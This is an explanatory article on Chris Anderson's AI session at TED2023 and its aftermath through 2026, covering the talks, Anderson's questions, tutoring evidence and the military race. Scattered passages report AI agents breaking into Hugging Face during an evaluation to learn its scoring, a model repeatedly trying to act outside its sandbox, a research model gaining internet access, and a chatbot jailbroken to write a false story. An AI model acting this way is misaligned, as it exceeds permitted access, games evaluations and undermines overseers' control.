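# Chris Anderson's AI programme at TED2023, "Possibility"

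## How Anderson built the AI programme

TED2023 was the main annual conference of TED, a nonprofit that stages short talks and puts them online for free. It took place in Vancouver from 17 to 21 April 2023 under the theme "Possibility". Chris Anderson, the head of TED, gave artificial intelligence its own session on Tuesday 18 April. The six speakers were Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI; Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and author; Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone; Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI; and Sal Khan, the founder of the online school Khan Academy. Brockman, Wang and Khan were building AI or products on top of it, while Choi, Marcus and Yudkowsky gave conflicting warnings about it.

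### TED and its curator

TED started as a yearly conference in Monterey, California, for people in technology, entertainment and design, the three fields that gave it its name. According to TED's biography of Anderson, he trained as a journalist, became fascinated by personal computers in 1984, edited one of Britain's early computer magazines, and a year later founded a publishing company with a $25,000 bank loan. At its peak the company published 150 magazines and websites. His private foundation bought TED in 2001, and he became its curator in 2002. He widened the conference to include science, business and global problems, began posting talks online in 2006, and from 2009 let local organisers run their own events under the name TEDx. TED reports about a billion online views a year. In *Web Summit 2022*, an interview from November 2022 (Tomé and Anderson, 2023), he introduced himself by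 saying "I guess I'm the head of TED".

Curation at TED means choosing the speakers, their order and the length of their talks, and, when Anderson is hosting, the questions he asks them on stage. It usually also means weeks of work on each talk. Strickler describes this process from a speaker's side in *Some things are worth the wait*. A TED curator answered each draft with specific and sometimes wounding notes. Three weeks later, Strickler gave the talk from memory at a dress rehearsal in TED's offices, with Anderson and the other curators watching. One speaker in the AI session had much less time to prepare.

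### Where AI stood in April 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than five months before the conference. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. Signatories of this "pause letter" included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Cool Hunting's *TED 2023* (2023).

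Some terms from that debate were still unfamiliar to most people. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, uses a slightly stricter definition that covers all the cognitive tasks people can do, according to the cardiologist Eric Topol, who heard him speak that October. Brockman closed his Vancouver talk with OpenAI's stated mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Concern about alignment grows as AI becomes more capable, because people can switch off and correct a chatbot that misreads its instructions but might not be able to do so with a superintelligence.

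### What Anderson said the programme was for

TED wrote the theme text before the event and did not mention AI in it. TEDxJacksonville (2023) reprinted the text to advertise a screening. TED complained that "zero-sum battles between divided groups", in which one side can gain only what the other loses, were consuming public conversation. It offered an "antidote" in the form of a week in "a strange and beautiful space called the adjacent possible", with dreamers, inventors, entrepreneurs and builders as guides. The phrase "adjacent possible" comes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who used it for whatever lies one step beyond what already exists. Kauffman spoke on the opening day. The text gives no indication that the speakers would include someone who thinks the next invention could be the last.

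Anderson was interested in AI well before ChatGPT. When TED announced the speakers for its 2019 conference, "Bigger than us", he listed what the theme might mean and put AI first, ahead of the arc of history and cosmology, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the speaker lineup for TED2019* (2019). A single mention in a list is too little to show that he had a plan. For TED2023, the known statements about AI all date from the week of the conference.

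In an interview that week about the conference as a whole, Anderson told Good Good Good (2023), a publication devoted to hopeful news, that the intention was "to understand the world as it really is", not specifically to present good news. He said an accurate picture would be brighter than the usual one because people evolved to pay more attention to threats and because good things take longer to come together than bad ones. He added that the future "isn't predetermined; it's created by people".

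That reasoning seems at odds with the AI session. If people are built to overrate threats, a curator has grounds to discount the most frightening speaker available, yet Anderson went out of his way to add one. His remarks from the stage come closer to explaining why. In MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson*, a commentary written from inside the theatre, he calls the advent of AI "as significant as the advent of the internet" and "the most important conversation we will be having". He also said the conversation could not be left to technologists, politicians or creative people alone, since "everyone's future is being affected".

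TED set the cheerful theme first, and Anderson made the case for a public argument about AI during the event. The two are compatible if "possibility" includes bad possibilities. But the theme text gives no sign that TED originally meant it that way, and it would be wrong to treat the session as carrying out a plan announced in advance.

### The running order

Cool Hunting reported the speakers in the order Brockman, Choi, Marcus, Yudkowsky, Wang, Khan. Plex's *TED Talks*, a streaming catalogue that lists the week's full stage programme item by item, has the same order. The lengths below are those of the videos TED later published. They come from TED's download list, except for Yudkowsky's and Wang's, which come from a TED playlist. They include any questions TED kept in, so they are only a rough guide to each person's time on stage.

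| Speaker | Position in 2023 | Video | Questions from Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | Co-founder and president, OpenAI | 30:05 | Yes |
| Yejin Choi | Professor, University of Washington | 15:59 | Yes |
| Gary Marcus | Cognitive scientist and author | 13:59 | Yes |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI alignment researcher | 10:32 | Yes |
| Alexandr Wang | Chief executive, Scale AI | 9:52 | None reported |
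| Sal Khan | Chief executive, Khan Academy | 15:33 | None reported |

TED mentions a question-and-answer exchange with Anderson in its descriptions of Choi's talk, *Why AI is incredibly smart — and shockingly stupid*, and Marcus's talk, *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023). His exchanges with Brockman and Yudkowsky appear in press accounts and transcripts. The coverage mentions no exchange with Wang or Khan, but it is thin enough that a short one could have gone unreported.

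The six videos run for 96 minutes in total. Brockman has almost a third of that, three times as much as Yudkowsky. The three people building AI or using it in their products have more time than the three critics, 55.5 minutes to 40.5, though Brockman spent part of his half hour answering Anderson's doubts.

Brockman opened the programme with live demonstrations of tools that most of the audience had never seen, so each critic had to follow a display of what the technology could do. Choi, Marcus and Yudkowsky then spoke one after another, with increasing alarm. Choi spoke about current models' failures in common sense, Marcus about misinformation and the need for global governance, and Yudkowsky about extinction. Wang turned to military competition. Khan's talk on an AI tutor for schoolchildren, the most hopeful since Brockman's, came last, just before the break. Short films separated some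 of the speakers, including a BBC clip of Arthur C. Clarke predicting AI at the 1964 New York World's Fair, which ran just before Marcus.

Viewers elsewhere could get a different balance of talks. At a screening of conference talks that month, the University of Limerick (2023) scheduled Brockman, then Choi, then Khan. The audience for that hour heard about AI's lapses in common sense but missed the warnings about governance and extinction that had followed Choi's talk in Vancouver.

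### Yudkowsky's late invitation

Yudkowsky was not in the original plan. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he opens by saying that AI was moving so fast that he had learned only on Friday that he was wanted in Vancouver. He adds that he has no slides and six minutes. That Friday was 14 April, three days before the conference opened and four days before he spoke. VC Cafe (2023), the blog of an investor who attended, says the invitation came a week before the conference and that Yudkowsky read the talk from his phone. Yudkowsky's account is better evidence for the date, and it fits what Anderson told the audience on the day of the talk.

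Anderson said on stage, in MediaPost's paraphrase, that TED had invited Yudkowsky only days before to add an even more urgent voice to the discussion. Any other reasons have to be inferred. The pause letter had appeared three and a half weeks earlier and had moved the argument about extreme risk from specialist forums into the newspapers. Without Yudkowsky, the session's critics would have been Choi and Marcus, who mostly criticised the systems of the time, and nobody would have argued at length that a much more capable system might end human life. A programme that ignored that position in April 2023 would have looked out of date by the time the videos came out.

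The haste limited how fully Yudkowsky could make his case. Six minutes is very little for an argument that depends on several unfamiliar steps, and he told the audience that even twenty minutes and months of preparation would not have let him answer every hopeful reply. He also had no time for the drafts and rehearsals that Strickler describes. Anderson partly made up for this with questions, which fill more than four of the video's ten and a half minutes, a larger share than TED speakers normally get. TED at first kept the recording behind a paywall on its conference site. A TEDx channel then put it on YouTube, apparently by accident, and took it down before the official release.

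A year later, in *TED, AI, and the test of time*, Marcus (2024) called TED "a pretty optimistic place, on the whole" and praised it for giving the floor to AI's darkest pessimist as well as to two realists, meaning Choi and himself. He had an interest in describing the lineup this way. But he had also spoken on the stage, and his remark about TED's optimism suggests how unusual the Friday invitation was.

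### How much of the week was about AI

Marcus also wrote that 2023 was the first year AI was a central focus at TED. In *Postcard from an AI-centric TED* (2023), published the morning after the opening, Axios' reporter in Vancouver likewise found AI "everywhere" and expected it to dominate the week's programme and the surrounding exhibits.

The first day began with "Song of the Ambassadors", an opera by the writer and musician K Allado-McDowell, with visuals by the artist Refik Anadol, both of whom work with AI. Tom Graham, the chief executive of the deepfake company Metaphysic, then demonstrated his product on Anderson. As the two talked on stage, Graham's voice came through the monitors sounding like Anderson's, and after a while his face on the screens turned into Anderson's too. Graham told the audience that what his company built worried him and should worry them too. Karen Bakker, a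 professor at the University of British Columbia, described how researchers use AI to detect and interpret animal sounds too high or too low for human ears. VC Cafe noted that some had tried to talk back to bees, with little success so far.

AI came up less often after Tuesday morning. Luis von Ahn, the head of the language-learning company Duolingo, had just launched a tutor that ran on GPT-4, but his talk was mainly about motivation, and TED published it as "How to make learning as addictive as social media". On Thursday 20 April, the date given in TheTVDB's *In conversation Chris Anderson* (2024), four people who make or curate art with AI gave talks and then joined Anderson for a group conversation. The same series of items began with his interview of Shou Chew, the chief executive of TikTok. The published video of that interview runs 39 minutes, longer than Brockman's talk and questions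 combined. Imran Chaudhri, a former Apple designer, later presented a small wearable AI device meant to take over some of the work of a phone. Reviewers harshly criticized the device, the Humane AI Pin, when it reached customers in April 2024, and Humane stopped selling it in February 2025.

The Plex catalogue lists 133 items, of which 91 are live talks, performances and conversations and 42 are short films, clips and recorded introductions. By a rough and generous count, 16 of the live items, a little under a fifth, were about AI or made substantial use of it. Nine of these were among the first 16 live items, which ended with Khan's talk on Tuesday, and the other seven were among the 75 that followed. About ten of the short films were also made with AI or about it, including a poem to a toaster and a rap about cats, so AI came up between talks even on days when no speaker raised it.

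"AI-focused" is therefore a fair description of only the first day and a half, when most of the press reports appeared. By Wednesday Axios had narrowed its own claim, saying in *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) that AI had dominated "the early part" of the conference. The other days covered civil wars, ageing populations, crop yields, suicide prevention, boys' education and many other subjects. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, presented a $70 million project to edit whole communities of microbes, initially to cut methane from cows and prevent childhood asthma. The Audacious Project, TED's collaborative fund for large charitable ventures, announced a record $1 billion in grants. The technology investor who writes VC Cafe ranked a talk by a woman who helps people prepare for death among the best of the week.

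TED kept AI on the programme after 2023, featuring it prominently in a session at the 2024 conference. In 2025, TED summed up the week by citing the technology's "awe-inspiring potential and sobering risks".

### Max Tegmark and TED AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, did not speak at the Vancouver session, though he sometimes appears in recollections of it. None of the 133 items in the Plex catalogue names him, and TED lists his talk, "How to keep AI under control" (12:06), under a different event, TEDAI 2023. That event took place in October, the date TED gives for another of its talks, *The evolution of AI* (Hoffman and Scott, 2023). The two conferences are easy to mix up because TED published both sets of talks in the same place, Anderson appeared at the second, and Tegmark is the president of the Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter was on people's minds during the first.

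TED AI was a separate one-day meeting in San Francisco that Sam DeBrower organised with Anderson. Topol, one of more than thirty speakers, gives the date as 17 October and recalls that the quarrel between people who wanted to speed AI up and people who wanted to slow it down was "center stage". Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, opened with the optimists' case. Tegmark argued the other side, and Topol regretted that the two never debated each other.

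Tegmark argued that superintelligence might be only a few years away and that, as things stood, people should expect machines to take control. He nevertheless offered what TED's summary of *How to keep AI under control* calls an optimistic vision for keeping AI working for people. In a talk that December, *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023), he explained that by safety he meant building systems for which the harmful outcome is impossible under the laws of physics, because guardrails only try to prevent harm, which is not enough against a superintelligent adversary. Topol also noted down a forecast from the San Francisco talk, that it would be two or three years "before we get outsmarted". That period ended in October 2026, and the forecast has come true for some kinds of intellectual work but not for others.

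## The case for building AI, and Anderson's questions

### Brockman's demonstrations

Greg Brockman began by asking ChatGPT, in front of the audience, to suggest a meal for after the conference and draw it. ChatGPT called on DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. He then asked for a shopping list and told ChatGPT to tweet it to TED's viewers. ChatGPT chose a tool for each step without being told which to use, sending the ingredients to the grocery service Instacart and drafting the tweet. TED's transcript, which *跟TED演讲学英文* reprints for Chinese learners of English, shows Brockman repeatedly stopping to inspect the work. He opened the prompt that ChatGPT had written for DALL-E, noted that he could still change the quantities on the Instacart page by hand, and pointed out that he could review the tweet before clicking "run". He said that people would be the managers and the AI would do the tedious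 part.

Brockman then explained how OpenAI trains such a system. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1950 suggested building a machine like a child and teaching it with rewards and punishments. The model first gains general skills by learning to predict text. It then produces several answers to a request, and a person says which are better. He claimed that this second step strengthens the whole process behind a good answer, letting the model infer what people want in situations it hasn't seen before.

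His example came from Khan Academy. When its staff first tried GPT-4, the model accepted pupils' mistakes, such as one plus one making three. Sal Khan spent 20 hours of his own time rating its responses, and over a couple of months OpenAI's team taught it to object to such errors.

Brockman admitted that good feedback is hard to give. He gave the example of a parent who checks only the floor of a child's room and may be teaching the child to stuff the toys in the closet. He proposed having AI help people check AI. He asked GPT-4 how much time had passed between two OpenAI blog posts, and it answered two months. He then told it to check with a web browser, and it searched, opened the posts and corrected its answer to two months and one week.

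For the last demonstration, Brockman uploaded a spreadsheet of about 167,000 AI papers from the past 30 years and asked for some exploratory graphs, without specifying which. ChatGPT inferred what the columns meant, wrote the code and plotted the number of authors per paper, the number of papers per year and the most common words in titles. The yearly graph dropped sharply in 2023. Brockman pointed out that the year was not over and asked for a fair projection, based on how much of 2022's output had appeared by 13 April. ChatGPT added the projection and also updated the graph's title, which he had not requested.

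Both corrections support his claim that people and AI can check each other's work, at least for small tasks. But the errors were easy to find. Anyone in the theatre could see that a third of a year had produced fewer papers than a full year, and the browser left links that a person could follow. Errors are harder to catch when the work looks fine to the person grading it, as with the toys in the closet. OpenAI met a version of this problem in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, the independent evaluator METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

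### The interview

Anderson told the audience that what they had seen was amazing "but it's also really scary". He first asked how a company of a few hundred people had beaten Google. Brockman credited the whole industry's progress in computing, algorithms and data. He then described how an OpenAI researcher had trained an early model to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and it surprised them by becoming excellent at telling positive reviews from negative ones, a task nobody had set it. Brockman said that from then on OpenAI knew it had to make such models bigger.

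Anderson called this emergence, the appearance of new abilities as a system grows, and asked Brockman for a moment that had astonished him. Brockman chose arithmetic. ChatGPT could add pairs of 40-digit numbers, sums it could not have memorised, yet it often failed to add a 40-digit number to a 35-digit one. It had learned a real but incomplete method. Brockman said OpenAI was getting better at forecasting such abilities, and had predicted GPT-4's performance on coding problems from models 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

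Anderson's central question was why, if larger models keep surprising their makers, there is not a huge risk of "something truly terrible emerging". Brockman replied that these were questions "of degree and scale and timing" and one reason to deploy incrementally, releasing successive systems to the public and learning from their use. He said that people can mark a sum at a glance but would have to read a book to judge a summary of it, so OpenAI should learn to supervise each kind of task properly before moving on to harder ones.

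Anderson said critics later in the session would argue that the models had no real understanding or common sense. He asked whether scale and feedback would lead to truth and wisdom, and whether Brockman could be sure of it. "The short answer is yes," Brockman said, adding that he believed things were headed that way. He said people had claimed for 70 years that neural networks would not work, and they had not been right yet. This was a fair reply to people who expected progress to stall, but it gave no reason to think that a more capable system would also be wiser.

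Anderson then asked how OpenAI's own conduct was responsible rather than reckless. He had understood that it began as a nonprofit that would hold the big companies to account and slow the field down if need be. Instead, the release of ChatGPT had sent Google and Meta scrambling to catch up, and some there complained that OpenAI was forcing them to release products without proper guardrails "or we die". Brockman replied that the alternative had always terrified him: building a very powerful system in secret, working out its safety afterwards and hoping to have got it right. Early releases, he said, let people see the machines in action while they were still imperfect and fairly weak. With GPT-3, the 2020 model, OpenAI had mainly feared that people would generate misinformation to tip elections, but "the number one thing was generating Viagra spam".

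For his last challenge, Anderson asked Brockman whether he would open a box that very probably held something glorious but had a one per cent chance of being Pandora's box and releasing unimaginable evils. "Absolutely not," Brockman said. "I think you don't do it that way." He recalled asking himself, in a hotel room in Puerto Rico soon after OpenAI's founding, whether he would rather that box were five years away or 500. He chose 500, to give people time to get it right.

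But he did not think the world offered that choice. Chips and algorithms improve regardless of what any one company does. If nobody puts the pieces together, unused potential builds up in an "overhang" that somebody will eventually release all at once, leaving no time to adjust. Anderson summed up the position as everyone's shared duty to raise an extraordinary child. Brockman accepted this, but warned that it "may shift".

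### What incremental deployment leaves open

Brockman's defence works well for errors that appear early, do limited damage and can be fixed, such as GPT-4's acceptance of wrong arithmetic. The Viagra story also shows that developers can misjudge how people will use a system, which is a good reason to watch real use. OpenAI tells a similar story about GPT-2, the 2019 model whose full version it at first withheld. *Our principles* says the worry behind that decision was misplaced but led the company to its release strategy. *How we think about safety and alignment* states the lesson as a general rule, that OpenAI cannot predict every problem from theory and must test systems in the real world.

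Both stories are about weak models. The fact that GPT-3 was harmless is poor evidence about a far more capable system, and OpenAI at first offered GPT-3 only to approved customers, which presumably helped limit misuse. The method also depends on a small failure coming before any large one, in time for people to notice and respond. If the first serious failure could not be undone, nobody would be able to use the feedback. Yudkowsky made this argument an hour or so later, saying that humanity gets only one try.

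Suppose Anderson's one per cent is the independent chance of irreversible disaster at each release. The chance of getting through *n* releases is then 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls to about one half after 69 releases. Smaller steps help only if each one teaches people enough to make the next one safer. Brockman believed it would, but the absence of disasters so far cannot establish that.

He also left the question about rivals largely unanswered. In his overhang argument, chips and algorithms improve independently of OpenAI, but Anderson's complaint was that OpenAI had sped up that progress. Even if OpenAI is right that secrecy is dangerous, it may still have started a race.

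### OpenAI's pauses and its proposed limits

Brockman had spoken of what the public would learn from released systems and had hardly mentioned training and testing, where OpenAI's alarming incidents of 2026 took place. In July OpenAI described a new model that often kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, when earlier models would have stopped. After the Hugging Face attack, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. New monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

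A second pause followed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. During the pause OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press).

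These delays to valuable work were real but short. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both slowing parts of their work but not stopping. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI now calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It concedes that such documents will be hard to make rigorous because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Brockman's argument on stage in 2023 had relied on progress being smooth and increasingly predictable.

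On 30 November, four years to the day after ChatGPT's release, Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that all leading laboratories accept limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to restrict it. Its two principles are that the limits may loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a laboratory must show it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes a warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The warning goes well beyond Brockman's 2023 position and describes a problem that better feedback would not solve.

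OpenAI suggests perplexity as a yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p* to each word or word-fragment that comes next, its perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*. A perplexity of 10 means that the uncertainty in each prediction is, on average, equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to compute, but it mostly tracks the first stage of training. The persistence that worried OpenAI in 2026 appeared when models used tools to pursue goals, and a perplexity score could miss that.

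The proposal also leaves out where the first limit should be and what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since a duty to prove safeguards first would bind a company if anyone enforced it, though until then it is a statement of intent. Anthropic made a smaller but firmer commitment the same day. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

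It is hard to tell how far Brockman has changed his mind. Collective restraint is not a new idea to him. In May 2023, a month after TED, he, Altman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever published a post on governing superintelligence, covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, that raised the possibility of an agreed cap on the yearly growth of AI capability. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reported that Altman told the New York Times on 18 November that the two signatories of the 2026 post both think handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differ on the risks and safeguards.

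The 2026 proposal is hard to reconcile with the overhang argument. If laboratories stop at a threshold while chips and algorithms keep improving, they build up the unused potential that Brockman warned Anderson about. Whoever broke the agreement could then jump further ahead than before.

### Khan's tutor and the evidence on tutoring

Sal Khan described the most concrete benefit of AI in the session. In the talk TED published as *How AI could save (not destroy) education*, he argued that schools were worrying too much about cheating and that AI could give every pupil a personal tutor and every teacher an assistant. He said that individual tutoring produces very large gains and that no school system can afford a human tutor for each child, but software can tutor them at a small fraction of the cost.

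Khan demonstrated Khanmigo, a tutor that Khan Academy had built on GPT-4. When a pupil asked it for the answer to an algebra problem, it declined and asked what the first step might be. When the pupil made a mistake, it asked them to explain their reasoning and guessed that they had applied a minus sign to only one of two terms in brackets. It could also play a character from a novel, argue the other side of a debate or take turns writing a story with a pupil. For teachers, it gave full answers and helped plan lessons.

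The study Khan relied on was by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who in *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984) summarised experiments by two of his doctoral students. They compared conventional classes with pupils taught individually or in very small groups, over about three weeks of lessons on probability or map-making. The average tutored pupil finished two standard deviations above the average of the conventional class, ahead of about 98 per cent of it. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread.)

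Few researchers now expect tutoring to do so much. The experiments were short and tested only what the pupils had just studied, and the tutored pupils also got extra tests and corrections. Kurt VanLehn, in *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems* (2011), put the typical benefit of a human tutor at 0.79 standard deviations. He also found that the better tutoring programs of the time came close, at 0.76, which supports Khan's case for software but suggests that the gain he cited is too large. Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan pooled 96 randomised trials of human tutoring in *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (2020) and found a gain of 0.37 standard deviations. That would move an average pupil ahead of about 64 per cent of classmates, which is still a good result for a school programme.

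Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors. The most encouraging was in Sierra Leone, where teachers led pupils in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Google DeepMind, which was assessing its own product, reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there. Stronger pupils gained most, so the tutor probably widened the gap between them and the rest.

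In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, a setup closer to what Khan had shown in Vancouver. Scores rose slightly, by about as much as with Khan Academy alone. Pupils seldom used the tutor, so the study is weak evidence about how well an AI tutor teaches a child who works with it. But the low use exposes an assumption in Khan's talk that pupils would want to ask the tutor questions, as those on screen always did.

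The result was worse at a US university. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same courses, taught by 30 instructors, with and without access to an AI tutor. Access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, as much as human tutoring had raised scores in the pooled trials. Students who can get help at any hour may do less of the thinking themselves, but the fall in grades does not show that this caused it.

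Khan's forecast therefore looks half right. AI has made tutoring cheap, and in Sierra Leone, where teachers made the tutor part of the lesson, it brought a worthwhile gain, about an eighth of the effect Bloom had reported. In Tennessee, AI tutoring went mostly unused.

### Wang and the military race

Towards the end of his talk, Khan said that a halt driven by fear would slow down only the people who follow rules, while authoritarian governments and criminals sped up. He credited the point to Alexandr Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the first atomic bomb was built and where his parents worked as physicists. In his talk, *War, AI and the new global arms race*, Wang said that AI would change warfare as deeply as nuclear weapons had. He had visited China and was alarmed by its use of facial recognition to watch its own people. He argued that if such a government led in military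 AI, democracies could no longer deter it.

An AI system for finding targets or planning supplies is only as good as the data it learns from, and Wang complained that the United States, with the world's largest fleet of military hardware, throws away most of the data that hardware records. He wanted the armed forces to collect and prepare this data with help from technology companies. As an example, he described how his company, Scale AI, had used AI on satellite images to find damaged buildings in Ukrainian cities.

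Scale's main business was preparing data for AI. In January 2022 it had won an agreement to sell such services to US government agencies, worth up to about $250 million, so Wang was recommending that governments buy more of what he sold. His argument could still be correct, and he knew the subject well from running the company. But his claim that data decides wars deserves more suspicion than the same claim from a general with no financial stake in the company. Wang pressed the theme again in January 2025, when Scale took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. That June Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale for about $14 billion and hired Wang to lead its AI work.

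The main objection to Wang's case is that racing makes accidents more likely. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each able to move faster by skimping on safety. The danger can rise with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It also rises as teams learn more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to skimp. The model assumes that finishing first is worth almost everything, which fits a superintelligence better than a program that sorts satellite images. A steady lead might well deter an attack in most of the military uses Wang described, but winning a race to build the systems that worried Yudkowsky would be no protection if the winner could not control them.

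OpenAI's 2026 post includes both sides of this disagreement. It acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, and it calls for shared rules so that careful laboratories are not left behind. A government that agreed with Wang would want to know that its rivals were following those rules, but Altman and Brockman have not said who would check.

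## The three warnings, and how they differ

Choi, Marcus and Yudkowsky all disagreed with Brockman, but not all for the same reason. Choi and Marcus thought the AI of 2023 was too unreliable for the jobs people were giving it, while Yudkowsky feared later systems that would be very good at their jobs. An AI that reasoned better and made fewer mistakes would answer much of Choi and Marcus's criticism, but Yudkowsky thought it would bring the danger closer. Anderson questioned each of them afterwards.

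### Choi and the wet clothes

Choi told the audience about three everyday questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. One was how long 30 pieces of clothing take to dry in the sun if five pieces take five hours. The answer is still five hours, given enough room, because the clothes dry at the same time. GPT-4 answered 30 hours, apparently because it worked out one hour per garment and multiplied.

Another question was how to measure six litres with a 12-litre jug and a six-litre jug. Filling the smaller jug is enough. GPT-4 proposed four steps of filling and pouring, which would leave 12 litres in the large jug and none in the small one. Its answer wrongly placed the six litres in the small jug. Jug puzzles usually need several pourings, so GPT-4 was probably copying the pattern of the usual solution. It also predicted that a cyclist would get a flat tyre on a bridge suspended over nails and broken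 glass.

Choi said that developers could patch such errors with more training examples, but that people get the answers right without any. Her later tests, which Davis recounts in verse in *Whack-A-Mole*, support her. In June 2023 GPT solved the original clothes question. Choi then told it that five garments took ten hours to dry, and it said 20 garments would take 40. Two months later it solved that version too, so she asked about a shirt that dries in three hours and a pair of trousers that takes five. It said two shirts would take six hours. A poem about a few trials is weak evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect if the model was learning answers and missing the principle.

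Today's leading models answer all three of the stage questions correctly. They still combine great ability with odd failures, but the question about wet shirts no longer demonstrates this.

Choi's broader claim was that size alone would not produce common sense. She compared the attempt to trying to reach the Moon by making the world's tallest building an inch taller at a time. Anderson objected that most people had seen a "breathtaking acceleration", with each new level of scale seeming to bring something like wisdom. He also asked what a child has apart from more input and some feedback. Choi replied that children form hypotheses and test them on the world. She accepted that scale had brought real learning, but said nobody yet knew whether it would be enough.

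That answer has held up better than the comparison with the building. Developers have made models larger, but since late 2024 they have also trained them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and have let them run code and look at the results. This is roughly the experimenting that Choi said was missing. It also takes enormous computing power, so it hardly supports the case for small models.

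The three problems Choi named at the start do not depend on any of these failures. The largest models cost so much to train that only a few companies can afford it. Those companies gain power, and outside researchers cannot properly inspect what they build. The computing also has a large carbon footprint. Choi asked Anderson whether people would want a few companies to own such models even if larger models did gain common sense, and that question becomes more pressing as models improve. Some developers now publish models that anyone can download and study. The best of these trail the strongest closed models by some months, and they usually come without their training data.

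Choi wanted that data to be public. Companies train models on raw web text, examples written for training, and human judgments of the models' answers. They mostly keep the last two secret, although both do much to shape a model's values. Choi's teams at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI were building public collections of commonsense facts and moral norms. They were also using a large model to generate knowledge that people could read and correct, then training much smaller models on it. Training small models on the output of large ones has since become routine, though mostly to save money, and somebody still has to build the large model first. Choi told Anderson that she did not think smaller was always better.

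She illustrated the need for norms with a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible kills people for raw material. She said that forbidding it to kill people would not be enough, since it might then destroy all the trees. She blamed the disaster on the AI's lack of a basic understanding of human values. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks a superintelligence could understand that people object to dying and still not care. Current models can explain at length why breaking into another company's computers is wrong, yet OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Teaching a model norms may do little to make it follow them.

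### Marcus and invented facts

Marcus was worried about falsehoods, whether or not anyone intended them. A friend of his took about ten minutes to get past a chatbot's guardrails and have it write a false story about TED conspiring with space aliens. Other falsehoods were accidental, such as one system's report that Elon Musk had died in a car crash in March 2018. Someone had died in a Tesla that year, and Marcus thought the system had combined fragments of real news about Tesla and Musk without keeping track of who had done what.

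ChatGPT also invented a sexual harassment scandal about a real law professor, Jonathan Turley, and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. According to CTech's *This is the teenage phase of AI*, when a Post reporter later asked about such cases, ChatGPT declined to answer, but Microsoft's Bing, which ran on GPT-4, repeated the accusation. One of its sources was a real USA Today column by Turley himself.

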